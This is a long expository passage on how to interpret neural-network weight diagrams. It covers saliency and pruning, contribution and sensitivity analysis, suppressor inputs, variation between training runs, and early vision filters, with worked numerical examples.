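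A slope describes the effect of a small change, whereas a reader who calls a weight important usually means that the network would do much worse without it. The cost of deleting the weight also depends on the curvature E″, the rate at which the slope itself changes. To second order, setting the weight to zero changes the error by

−w (dE/dw) + ½E″w².

The slope of a settled weight is −(h/e)w, which gives

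cost of deletion = (h/e)w² + ½E″w².

Both terms grow with the square of the weight, so if two weights have the same curvature, deleting the larger one increases the error more. But curvatures can differ greatly. The table below shows four weights that would all settle at 2 without decay. In this example, h/e is 0.01 and the error is an exact parabola in each weight.

| Curvature | Settled weight | Cost of deletion |
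|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.0003 |

On a Hinton diagram, the first square would have only 9 percent more area than the second, although deleting the first weight raises the error ten times as much. The last weight is almost useless, and its square is suitably small. Weight decay shrinks weights whose curvature is well below h/e, but hardly affects those well above it.

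With stronger decay, the sizes of the weights would better reflect their importance. With h/e = 1, the first two weights would settle at 1.00 and 0.18. But the first would be at only half its best value, so the network would do its task less well. Plaut and Hinton described weight decay as a compromise between minimizing the error and minimizing the sum of the squared weights, and chose a very slight decay.

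### Deleting weights from a digit network

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a network by removing the weights that mattered least. They defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in training error caused by deleting it, and rejected the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". Their estimate was

saliency = ½E″w².

This is the second term of the deletion cost above. The first term is missing because they assumed that training had reached a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero.

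"Optimal Brain Damage" tested saliency, an estimate of how much deleting a weight would raise the error, on a network that read handwritten and printed digits. The network had about 100,000 connections, but many of them shared a weight, so training adjusted only 2,578 separate numbers. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error significantly less than deleting the smallest weights first. Deleting weights at random did so much worse that the results would not fit on the same graph. In this network, size was therefore a useful guide to a weight's importance, but saliency was a better one.

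The saliencies also predicted the total increase in error well until about 800 of the 2,578 numbers had been deleted. After that, the error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this partly to interactions between weights, which their estimate left out. When they retrained the network after deletion, they could remove about 1,500 numbers with almost no loss of performance on the training or test examples.

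Le Cun and colleagues also charted the saliencies for an earlier digit network with 10,000 adjustable numbers, and were surprised to find that several large groups of these numbers were expendable. They removed the whole second-to-last layer, which halved the size of the network. The squared error on the test examples rose by half, but the network classified slightly more of them correctly. They don't mention how large the weights in that layer were, so we can't tell whether a Hinton diagram would also have suggested removing it.

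*Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, objects more strongly to deleting the smallest weights. According to the paper, this often removes the wrong weights, because a small weight can be necessary for a low error. It also criticizes Le Cun and colleagues for treating each weight separately.

The importance of a weight can depend on the other weights. In an extreme case, two inputs are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. Suppose the best sum is 2 and the error is ½(sum − 2)². Training might produce weights of 5 and −3. Deleting the 5 raises the error by 12.5, and deleting the −3 raises it by 4.5, but deleting both raises it by only 2 because the two weights mostly cancel each other. A reader would see two large squares, although a single weight of 2 or two weights of 1 would give the same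 output. Weight decay helps because it favours two weights of 1, which have the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds up to 2.

### Inputs that hardly vary

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. If a network has a weight of 3 for a person's height in metres, it needs a weight of only 0.03 for height in centimetres. The network's output is the same, but the square has a hundredth of the area.

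An input that hardly varies can therefore have a large weight and little influence. Suppose input A is either 0 or 1, with a weight of 2, and input B is either 0.50 or 0.52, with a weight of 10. B's square has five times the area of A's, but switching A changes the total input by 2, while switching B changes it by only 0.2. Most of what B adds is a constant 5, which a bias could supply instead.

Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input before drawing the diagram corrects this. If each input takes its two values equally often, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.01, so the corrected sizes are 1 for A and 0.1 for B.

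Saliency deals with units too, but not with constants. For a single example, Le Cun and colleagues show that

E″ = (curvature with respect to the unit's total input) × x²,

where x is the activity at the sending end. The saliency therefore depends on (wx)², which is the same for metres and centimetres. The average of (wx)² is 2 for A and about 26 for B, so B would appear to be much more important. That is correct if nobody adjusts anything after the deletion, because the total input would suddenly drop by about 5. If the bias can make up for the drop, however, losing B does almost no harm. Le Cun and colleagues recommended retraining after each round of deletions, but they calculated the saliencies beforehand.

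### Pixels that are always off

In images of centred digits, some corner pixels may be blank in every training example. Back-propagation finds the slope of the error with respect to a weight by multiplying the slope with respect to the receiving unit's total input by the sending unit's activity. If a pixel's activity is always zero, the slope for each of its outgoing weights is also zero, and without weight decay those weights keep their starting values.

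That starting value is usually random. Plaut and Hinton explain that two hidden units with the same connections and the same weights would always receive the same changes, so training has to begin with small random differences. The weight image then keeps a patch of random squares wherever the input was always blank. For example, a corner pixel's weight might stay at its starting value of 0.25 while training brings the weight of a useful pixel nearby to 0.20, so the useless weight would have the larger square.

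Weight decay removes these leftovers only if training runs long enough. At Plaut and Hinton's rate of 0.001 percent per update, a weight that received no other changes would still have about 90 percent of its starting size after their 10,000 updates, and would take about 69,000 updates to shrink by half. The problem did not arise with their sounds because even the background had some energy.

A drawing of the weights before training shows which weights are left over from initialization, since their squares will be in the same places with the same colours in both drawings. Inputs that were zero in every training example are also easy to find, and their cells can be left empty.

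Preparing the images differently can change the pattern without removing it. If a program subtracts each image's mean brightness, as Guerzhoy advised, a blank pixel becomes slightly negative and training changes its weight. But all the blank pixels in an image have the same value, so their weights to a given unit all change by the same amount. The random differences between these weights remain, while the weights all shift together towards black or white.

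These weights are harmless only while their pixels stay blank. If a later digit reaches into a corner, the random weights there will affect the total. A network might make mistakes on shifted digits partly for this reason.

### Different weights, same network

Even with ideal inputs, two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same outputs. For example, a rectified unit passes on its total input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying all of its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number therefore multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the change.

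| | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Incoming side multiplied by 10 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.3 |

When both inputs are 1, the original unit has an activity of 0.3 and sends on 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The altered unit has an activity of 3 and sends on 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The two units also send on equal values for every other input, so nobody could distinguish them by testing the network's behaviour. Yet the squares in the altered unit's weight image are ten times as large.

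This weakens Hinton's case for giving all hidden units a common scale, at least for rectified units. A common scale lets a reader compare the sizes of the incoming weights correctly, but the comparison may mean little without the outgoing weights. The product of the incoming and outgoing weights is a better measure for one route through the network. In the table, this product is 1.2 for input 1 in both rows.

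Weight decay removes most of this freedom. It favours the equivalent version with the smallest sum of squares, in which the squared incoming weights and the squared outgoing weights have equal totals. If decay also applies to the bias, the unit in the table settles at incoming weights of 1.02 and −0.51, a bias of 0.26 and an outgoing weight of 1.17. Decay therefore makes sizes easier to compare between units as well as within them.

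The networks of the 1980s mostly used sigmoid units, which don't allow such rescaling. Doubling a sigmoid unit's total input makes the unit switch more sharply but doesn't double its activity. Rescaling the outgoing weights can compensate for rescaling the incoming ones only when the total input stays close to zero, where the curve is almost straight, and then only approximately.

A sigmoid unit does allow every sign to change at once. Plaut and Hinton used the function

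activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−total input)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms rather than the step size. If the total input changes sign, an activity of y becomes 1 − y. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and sends its activity through a weight of 3 to an output unit with a bias of −1. Reversing the hidden unit gives incoming weights of −2 and 1, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −3. The output unit's bias has to rise by 3, to 2, to make up for the difference.

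With the first input at 1 and the second at 0, the hidden unit's activity is 0.924 in the original version and 0.076 in the reversed one. The output unit's total is 1.77 in both versions, calculated as 3 × 0.924 − 1 in the original and −3 × 0.076 + 2 in the reversed one.

A weight image and its photographic negative can therefore belong to the same solution. The all-black unit in the T and C network, which turned off when part of a letter appeared, would become an all-white unit that turns on. The random starting weights determine which version appears. Decay has little effect on which one does, since reversing the signs leaves the sizes of all the weights unchanged and alters only the output unit's bias. When comparing two training runs, it is sensible to check whether a unit that seems missing from one has appeared in reverse.

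### Multiplying weights by activity

Researchers of the period knew that weights alone could mislead. In 1989, Dennis Sanger proposed contribution analysis, which combines each weight with the activity that passes through it. Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give the definition as

contribution = weight × activity of the sending unit × sign of the correct answer.

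The last factor is +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off, so a positive contribution always pushes the output toward its correct value.

Suppose an output unit receives input from two hidden units. The first has a weight of 5 and an activity of 0.02, so it contributes 0.1. The second has a weight of 1 and an activity of 0.9, so it contributes 0.9. On a Hinton diagram, the first weight's square would have five times the area of the second's, even though the first unit contributes less.

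Looking at contributions avoids several of the problems above. They don't depend on the units of an input, and an input that is always off contributes nothing. Rescaling a rectified unit doesn't change its contribution to the next layer. Reversing a sigmoid unit changes its contribution, but by the same amount for every example with the same correct answer.

The disadvantage is that there are many more numbers to examine, because each connection has only one weight but a separate contribution for every example. Sanger tested the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to turn written English into speech. The contributions formed a three-dimensional block of numbers whose axes were the output units, the hidden units and the examples. Sanger cut this block into slices. A slice for one output unit showed which hidden units shared responsibility for it, and a slice for one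 hidden unit showed which outputs it was responsible for. Each slice was still large, so Sanger summarized it with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of numbers that account for most of the variation.

The NETtalk analysis could distinguish functions carried out by one hidden unit from functions spread over many. A Hinton diagram can also suggest this difference, but it can't show whether two hidden units with large weights to the same output are active for the same words.

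Shultz and Elman found Hinton diagrams occasionally interesting, but thought they often mainly showed how complex the weights were and how much the weights varied between networks trained on the same problem. They trained three networks on a version of XOR with 100 pairs of numbers as inputs. The networks found different solutions and used different numbers of hidden units, but in all three the contributions separated the 100 examples into the same four groups of 25, one for each combination of low and high inputs. Comparing the weights would probably not have revealed this regularity, though three networks are a small sample.

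On the harder task of telling apart two interlocking spirals, the definition hid part of how the networks separated them, because it multiplied by the sign of the correct answer. Shultz and Elman suggested that leaving out that sign could be better, though a contribution's own sign would then no longer show whether it helped.

Contributions can also show whether a single connection is important. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria divides each contribution by the unit's total, including the threshold. If the result is above 1, removing the connection reverses the sign of the total and probably changes the answer. For instance, contributions of 3, −1 and −0.5 add up to 1.5. The first is twice the total, and without it the total would be −1.5.

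In a simple test network with as few hidden units as the task allowed, every example depended on at least one contribution of this kind. With more than about 150 hidden units, none did. A large network can therefore work without any one of its connections, including the one with the largest square in its Hinton diagram. Bullinaria used this in a model of reading with 300 hidden units, roughly ten times as many as necessary. The model was meant to imitate the gradual effects of brain damage, so losing one unit had to make little difference.

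### A large weight on an input with no signal

Contribution analysis doesn't help when inputs are correlated. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with two measurements of brain activity. The first contains a signal of interest s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only d.

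x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The Hinton diagram shows them as two squares of equal size and opposite colour. The second measurement contains no signal, although a reader might conclude from the diagram that the signal raises the first measurement and lowers the second.

Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor, because it improves a prediction only by removing noise from another input. Its weight is important in the sense that deleting it makes the output much less accurate. If s is 0 or 1 and d is 0 or 5, removing x₂ makes the output 5 too high half the time, an error much larger than the signal. The large square correctly shows that the network depends on x₂, but it isn't evidence that x₂ contains the signal.

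Haufe and colleagues give a second example, in which the suppressor has the larger weight. Two classes of data have different averages in the first measurement and the same average in the second. Because the noise in the two measurements is correlated, the best weight for the second measurement has the same sign as the weight for the first and is twice as large, so its white square is larger too. The second measurement alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the correct class, compared with 0.83 for the first alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

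The difference matters when somebody acts on the picture. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong part of the brain. The same weights are safe in a device that reads a patient's intentions, because only the output has to be right.

Their correction converts the weights, which they call a filter, into a pattern that shows how strongly the output's signal appears in each input. For one output,

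pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) / variance of the output.

The covariance matrix holds the variance of each input on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of inputs elsewhere. In the heartbeat example, if all four combinations of s and d are equally common, s has a variance of 0.25 and d has a variance of 6.25. The variance of x₁ is their sum, 6.5. The variance of x₂ and the covariance of the two inputs are both 6.25. The output equals s, so its variance is 0.25. The pattern is then

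for x₁: (6.5 × 1 + 6.25 × −1) / 0.25 = 1

for x₂: (6.25 × 1 + 6.25 × −1) / 0.25 = 0.

Drawn as squares, the pattern has one white square for x₁ and an empty cell for x₂.

The same thing can happen in a weight image, such as that of the 3 by 3 unit from the first section, whose eight black squares cancel its white centre under uniform light. Suppose the lighting is the same for every cell but varies between pictures, and the centre sometimes has an extra dot of strength s. Without the bias, the unit's sum is 4s, whatever the lighting. If the lighting and the dot vary independently, the pattern is a single white square in the centre. The black ring in the weight image only cancels the picture's overall brightness, though a reader might think the unit detects a dark ring. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so black surrounds in trained networks may often have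 this function.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, the correction only multiplies each weight by the variance of its input and by a constant shared by all the weights. Weights from uncorrelated inputs with equal variances can therefore be interpreted without the correction. Haufe and colleagues add that real brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

A pattern can also mislead a reader who takes it for a picture of what the network uses. If a third input were an exact copy of s and had a weight of zero, the output would still rise and fall with it, so its value in the pattern would be 1, the same as for x₁. Yet deleting that input would not change the output. Calculating a pattern also requires the data, so nobody can do it from a printed Hinton diagram alone.

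### Suppressors in recent work

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of a larger model, give the clearest measure of the discrepancy in current networks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared weights and patterns for 150 probes on two language models. The cosine of the angle between a probe's weights and its pattern was typically 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other, or about 73 and 77 degrees. The patterns were almost identical to the difference between the average activities of the two classes, with a typical cosine of 0.99.

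Haufe and colleagues show that the two agree exactly for ordinary least-squares classifiers, so the figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks and the low figures are more informative. The weights also varied with the questions used to train the probe, while the difference between the averages was stable for each task and layer. A picture of these weights would be a poor guide to how the two classes differ.

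For this reason, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) favours the pattern for specifying a concept inside a model, even though the weights are better for detecting it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about concepts in deep vision networks, after finding that classifier weights picked up directions unrelated to the concept.

All these corrections are for linear sums. In a network with hidden layers, an input's effect can change from one example to the next, so no single set of weights describes it. PatternLocal, a method introduced by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, fits a linear approximation around one example and then corrects it with the covariances of similar examples.

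One of their tests has three inputs,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the answer depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A network can solve this by calculating (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. When s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, small increases in the three inputs change this product at rates of 1, 2 and 1. The suppressor x₃ seems to matter as much as x₁. After the correction, the values are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 0.

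On artificial images of simple shapes in noise, PatternLocal usually marked the pixels belonging to the shapes better than established methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, plain edge-detection filters, which don't use the trained network, did as well or better. Those shapes had sharp outlines, and the filters lost their advantage on brain scans with softer artificial lesions. PatternLocal also needs plenty of training data close to each example, with the images aligned, and Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating even the corrected pictures only as suggestive.

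Suppressors may not be the main problem with such pictures in practice. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a faint watermark to some images. In one version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information but could act as a suppressor. A third set of networks trained on images without watermarks.

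The first set of networks relied on the watermark. Their score on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue. But five popular methods for showing which pixels a network used marked the watermark strongly in all three cases, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the methods marked that area, while whether it had been a clue in training explained at most 3 percent.

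Clark and colleagues attribute this to the visual prominence of the watermark. The methods marked the watermark much less when small numbers, instead of large ones, represented bright parts of the image, as one would expect if the methods behaved like Sanger's product of weight and activity. Integrated Gradients, one of the five, is exactly that product for a single linear unit with a baseline of zero. A bright pixel can therefore get a large value from a modest weight. A weight image avoids this particular bias because it is drawn without a test image.

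## Can a hidden unit be understood from one picture of its weights?

Even when the size of each square is a fair guide to the importance of its weight, a weight image shows only which inputs turn a unit on or off. The unit's role in the network also depends on its outgoing weights and on the other hidden units. Plaut and Hinton argued that the best weights for one filter depend on all the other filters, which makes it hard to interpret one filter alone.

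### Identical pictures, opposite effects

An example network has three input cells, each 1 when lit and 0 when dark, and two hidden threshold units, P and Q. All the weights from the cells are +1, so both units have the same weight image, a row of three equal white squares. P has a bias of −0.5 and turns on when at least one cell is lit. Q has a bias of −1.5 and turns on when at least two are lit. The output unit has a weight of +5 from P, a weight of −5 from Q and a bias of −2.5.

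| Lit cells | P | Q | Output unit's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | −2.5 | off |
| 1 | on | off | 2.5 | on |
| 2 | on | on | −2.5 | off |
| 3 | on | on | −2.5 | off |

The output unit turns on only when exactly one cell is lit. When two or three cells are lit, P and Q are both on and their effects on the output cancel. Somebody who looked at either weight image would expect more light to make the output unit more likely to turn on, since every lit cell raises the totals of both hidden units.

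A display that includes biases and outgoing weights, as Hinton and Sejnowski's panels for the shifter did, contains everything a reader needs to work out what a hidden unit does. This takes a minute in a network with two hidden units, but it soon becomes difficult in a larger one because the reader has to combine the effects of all the hidden units for many different inputs.

### Units that seemed to do harm

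*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) shows that weight diagrams can be hard to interpret even for a network with only four hidden units. The diagrams for the driving network ALVINN showed each hidden unit's weights from the camera image and its weights to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Some units were easy to interpret. But one that appeared to detect the left edge of the road also had large weights from the column of pixels at the far right, and Pomerleau could not explain them. Other units had no obvious interpretation, and no diagram showed how the units worked together.

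Pomerleau's answer was sensitivity analysis, which measures what a hidden unit does as the input changes. A program presents images of a road at many positions and angles. For each image, it records the unit's activity, which in this network ranges from −1 to 1, and looks up the unit's weight to the output for the correct steering direction. It then multiplies the two:

contribution = activity × weight to the correct output.

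Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) presented hidden unit sensitivity analysis at a conference on autonomous systems, in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis*. The method resembles Sanger's contribution analysis, but the images follow a continuous order, so Pomerleau could plot the results as a surface over the range of road positions and angles.

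The weight diagram of one unit suggested that it supported left turns when the road was on the left. The measurements confirmed this and showed that the unit also supported steering straight. When the road ran straight ahead, the unit's activity and its weight to the straight-ahead output were both negative, so their product increased that output's total. For instance, an activity of −0.8 and a weight of −2 would add 1.6. A reader who thought of the unit as a left-turn detector would probably have missed this second contribution.

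In the network with four hidden units, only units 1 and 3 helped to turn on the correct output. Units 2 and 4 inhibited it for almost every road position and angle. Pomerleau doubted that these two units were as harmful as they seemed, because training and weight decay would have removed a harmful unit's outgoing weights. Unit 2's activity did not explain its role, since the unit responded to a wide range of roads. Pomerleau found the explanation by measuring the units' contributions to a wrong output, 15 places along the row from the correct one. Units 2 and 4 were crucial for keeping that output off, particularly on shallow turns, which the other two units did not handle.

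The evidence for this is strong, because the network has only one hidden layer and the hidden units' contributions to an output add up. Subtracting the contributions of units 2 and 4 gives exactly the total input that the wrong output would receive without them. But Pomerleau showed only one wrong output for each image, so the two units could matter less for other wrong outputs.

Sensitivity analysis also exposed faults that were hard to see in the weight diagrams. Pomerleau trained one network on a stretch of road with no left turns and another on a stretch with no turns. The analysis showed that the first network strongly inhibited the correct output whenever the road required a left turn, and that the second could not respond correctly to sharp turns in either direction.

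The method works only if the input has important features that a program can vary smoothly. Road position and angle are obvious choices for driving, but handwritten letters and speech may have no equally obvious features. For those tasks, Pomerleau thought grouping the inputs by the hidden activity they produce was probably more informative.

### Another run, another solution

A single display also shows only one of the solutions that training could have found. Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton trained their XOR network 339 times, each time from zero weights. The runs could still differ because the units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random. The solutions fell into eight classes, and the most common accounted for 54 percent of the runs.

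Someone who trained the network once and drew the result would have had a 46 percent chance of getting one of the less common solutions, and the picture would not have shown that it was uncommon. Two people each training it once would have got different classes of solution between 51 and 68 percent of the time, depending on how the remaining runs were divided among the classes.

The number eight may come from the task itself. One hidden unit can help solve XOR by picking out any one of the four input patterns. If we ignore the randomness and let signals pass only towards the output, each row below gives weights for an output unit that solves the task.

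| Hidden unit is on when | Weight from A | Weight from B | Weight from hidden unit | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both inputs are on | +2 | +2 | −4 | −1 |
| neither input is on | −2 | −2 | −4 | +3 |
| only A is on | −2 | +2 | +4 | −1 |
| only B is on | +2 | −2 | +4 | −1 |

Reversing the hidden unit, so that it is off for one pattern and on for the other three, gives four more solutions.

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that both inputs excite the output and that the hidden unit prevents a mistake when both are on. A reader who saw only the second would conclude that both inputs inhibit the output. The third row is the most misleading because A and B have weights of opposite sign, although the task treats them identically. Each description is correct for its own network, but none describes how networks solve XOR in general.

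A few extra runs would have revealed the problem. Five runs would include at least two classes about 94 percent of the time.

### Grouping inputs by hidden activity

The variation was greater in the text-to-speech network NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, trained many versions of it and found that very different sets of weights worked about equally well. They could understand some of the hidden units, including one that responded only to vowels, but they could not find units with the same function in different networks.

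They therefore compared patterns of activity across the whole hidden layer. A version with 80 hidden units had learned 79 correspondences between a letter and a sound. For each one, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit over all the cases in which the correspondence occurred, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering program measured the distance between every pair of lists,

distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₈₀ − b₈₀)²),

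and built a tree by repeatedly joining the closest lists or groups.

The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Within the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter. It grouped consonants by a mixture of factors, with more emphasis on similar sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The networks' final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details.

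Some of this agreement is automatic. Renumbering the hidden units only changes the order of the terms in the distance formula. Reversing a sigmoid unit turns activities of a and b into 1 − a and 1 − b, which leaves the squared difference unchanged. Two networks that differed only in these ways would have identical trees but quite different weight displays. The NETtalk networks must have differed in other ways too, or Sejnowski and Rosenberg could have matched the units of one network to those of another. The shared tree is therefore evidence of a regularity that weight pictures would not have shown.

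However, averages can hide what happens to individual words. Bullinaria clustered the hidden activity of a similar reading network for single words containing the letter "i". The network pronounced "give", "gibe", "pint" and "tint" correctly, but the tree placed "give" beside "gibe" and "pint" beside "tint", as if the network had learned the usual rules of pronunciation but not the exceptions. The distance formula treats all hidden units alike, although the outgoing weights make some units matter much more than others. Neither a weight image nor a tree of activities shows both the weights and the activity.

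### Shapes in noise

People easily see shapes in random patterns, including random images of weights. If each square in a 16 by 16 map were black or white with equal probability, the chance that all nine squares in a given 3 by 3 block had the same colour would be 1 in 256. Each map has 196 positions for such a block, so nine maps, one for each hidden unit in Hinton's digit network, would contain about seven solid blocks on average. A reader could easily mistake these blocks for detectors of small spots.

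Comparing the trained weights with a shuffled copy guards against this kind of mistake. When Ackley and colleagues shuffled the weights of their large encoder, many of its 780 pairs of codes had a cosine of 0.8 or more. No pair had been above 0.73 before the shuffle.

Shuffling the network's own weights was a better control than drawing random ones. With ten random weights per code, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, only about one pair in 780 would reach a cosine of 0.8. The shuffled weights produced many such pairs, probably because more of them had one sign than the other or because a few were very large. Compared with the random weights, a highest cosine of 0.73 would have looked unremarkable.

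Ackley and colleagues also treated each code as a pattern of hidden units that were on or off, and compared these patterns. Any two codes differed in at least two of the ten units, which the researchers considered very unlikely to happen by chance. If each unit were on or off at random, about eight of the 780 pairs of codes would differ in one unit or none, and the chance of having no such pair would be well below one in a thousand.

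Measurements of activity need the same kind of control. Bullinaria looked for a direction in the hidden activity that separated words with a long "i" from words with a short one. The score was the share of the variation along that direction that came from the difference between the groups, so 1 meant perfect separation. With 160 words the score was 1.0000, but it was also 1.0000 when Bullinaria assigned the words to groups at random. The network had 300 hidden units, more than the number of words, so almost any grouping could be separated.

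With all 511 relevant training words, the correct groups scored 0.98 and random groups 0.61. Despite this clear difference, the direction failed to classify new words that the network pronounced correctly. A shuffled control can rule out chance as the explanation for a pattern, but it doesn't show that the network uses the pattern.

### Layers without a layout

Weight images depend on the inputs having a natural arrangement. Pomerleau considered weight diagrams more useful for driving than for other tasks because spatial structure mattered so much. The output units also had a natural order, from left to right, so a reader could recognize the road in a hidden unit's input weights and the turn in its output weights.

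Weights into a second hidden layer are harder to interpret from a picture. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained one version of NETtalk with two hidden layers of 80 units each. A Hinton diagram of the 6,400 weights between those layers would have hidden units along both sides. Hidden units have no natural order, so no shape in the diagram would mean anything unless somebody had first found a meaningful way to arrange them.

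One possible remedy is to give a unit in the second layer a picture in the layout of the inputs. A program can multiply the weight image of each first-layer unit by that unit's outgoing weight and add up the results. This works exactly if the first-layer units are linear, but it can fail badly otherwise. In the network with P and Q, the output unit's combined picture would be

5 × (1, 1, 1) − 5 × (1, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 0).

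The picture would be blank, although the output unit responds reliably to exactly one lit cell.

A unit's activity is easier to use than its weights, because a program can record how a unit in any layer responds to a known input. But Shultz and Elman warned that it was unclear how to extend clustering to networks with several layers or with connections that skip a layer. Clustering produces a separate tree for each layer, and each tree leaves out any signals that bypass its layer.

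### What only the weights can show

A weight display still has advantages over these methods. It shows every weight between two layers, and drawing it requires no test inputs. Pomerleau's test images included left turns, which is how he found the network that could not make them. If the test images had come from the same stretch of road as the training images, sensitivity analysis would have revealed no fault. The weights determine how a unit responds to every possible image, including those nobody thought to test.

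Drawing the weights as squares loses some precision, but this may not matter much. In NETtalk, almost all the weights were between −2 and 2. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts of up to 0.5 in either direction to every weight, and the network performed almost as well as before. If a Hinton diagram has cells 10 pixels wide and a full cell stands for a weight of 2, rounding to whole pixels changes a weight by at most about 0.2. Somebody who also had the biases could measure the squares and rebuild a network that pronounced English nearly as well as the original.

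But someone can copy a network without understanding it. If a weight image suggests that a hidden unit detects some feature, four checks would make that interpretation much safer.

1. Train the network again from several random starts. Look for the same pattern in the new weight images, and also for its photographic negative. If neither recurs, the unit may belong to just one of many solutions.
2. Shuffle the weights within the unit's picture and measure the pattern again, for example by counting solid blocks of one colour. If the shuffled picture scores as high, chance is a sufficient explanation.
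3. Delete the unit and see which examples the network now gets wrong. If little changes, delete it together with similar units. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from deep networks both singly and in groups.
4. Record the unit's activity on examples with and without the supposed feature, and multiply it by the unit's outgoing weights to both correct and wrong outputs. The second half of this check is what explained units 2 and 4 in the driving network.

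## How did weight images carry over to deep vision networks?

Researchers who train networks on photographs still draw the first layer's weights arranged like the input, usually in grey levels or colours instead of squares. They call these weight images filters. Units in later layers have no direct connections to pixels, so researchers computed pictures of what each unit responds to. They later used those pictures to label the weights between hidden layers.

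### Patches that resemble cells of the visual cortex

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a network on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The network had to rebuild each patch from 192 learned patterns,

patch = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a₁₉₂φ₁₉₂,

where φ₁ is the first pattern and a₁ is the amount of it in the patch. Training reduced the error of the rebuilt patch and also a penalty on activity spread over many patterns. One penalty they used was log(1 + a²) for each amount a, apart from a scaling constant. Two amounts of 1 then cost 1.39 together, while amounts of 1.41 and 0 cost only 1.10, although the squares add up to 2 in both cases. Training therefore favoured descriptions that used a few patterns strongly.

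After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were short stripes or edges, each with its own position, angle and width. Simple cells in the visual cortex have receptive fields of this kind. Olshausen and Field drew negative values in black, positive values in white and zero in a fixed grey. They scaled each pattern separately to fill the grey scale, a practice Hinton warned about, so their figure shows the patterns' shapes but not their relative strengths.

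A unit's pattern in this network may differ from its receptive field, because overlapping patterns compete to account for the same part of a patch. Olshausen and Field therefore measured how each unit responded to single spots at every position, and the resulting maps looked very much like the patterns. The learned fields matched those in the brain less closely. They averaged 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells.

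Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, trained a network to account for what changes when a patch of a photograph moves by two pixels. Its weights also became small oriented fields, but the network used them to estimate movement. Viewers therefore couldn't tell from the weight images alone which task a network had learned.

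There is little evidence that Olshausen and Field's black and white patches descend from the Hinton diagram, despite the resemblance. Their paper cites Linsker's work and a 1995 learning method that Hinton helped develop, but no weight display from the 1980s. It instead compares the patches with the receptive fields that physiologists had measured in animals.

### Filters in colour

The connection is closer in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), a report from the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, so a unit has three weights per pixel, and Krizhevsky drew them as the red, green and blue components of one dot. A green region means strong positive weights from the green values, and a purple region means strong negative ones, because purple combines high red and blue with low green. Likewise, yellow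 means negative weights from the blue values, and turquoise means negative weights from the red values.

Krizhevsky used pictures of the weights to decide whether training was working. The first network was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has connections only between visible and hidden units. It had 8,000 hidden units and was trained on two million images of 32 by 32 pixels, but its filters showed no recognizable pattern. Training on patches of 8 by 8 pixels produced edge detectors, and a later network with 10,000 hidden units learned them from whole images.

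When images were not preprocessed to remove the correlations between pixels, every filter at first only copied a single point. This stage lasted so long that training could appear to have finished. The points eventually disappeared and edges formed, often at or near the same places.

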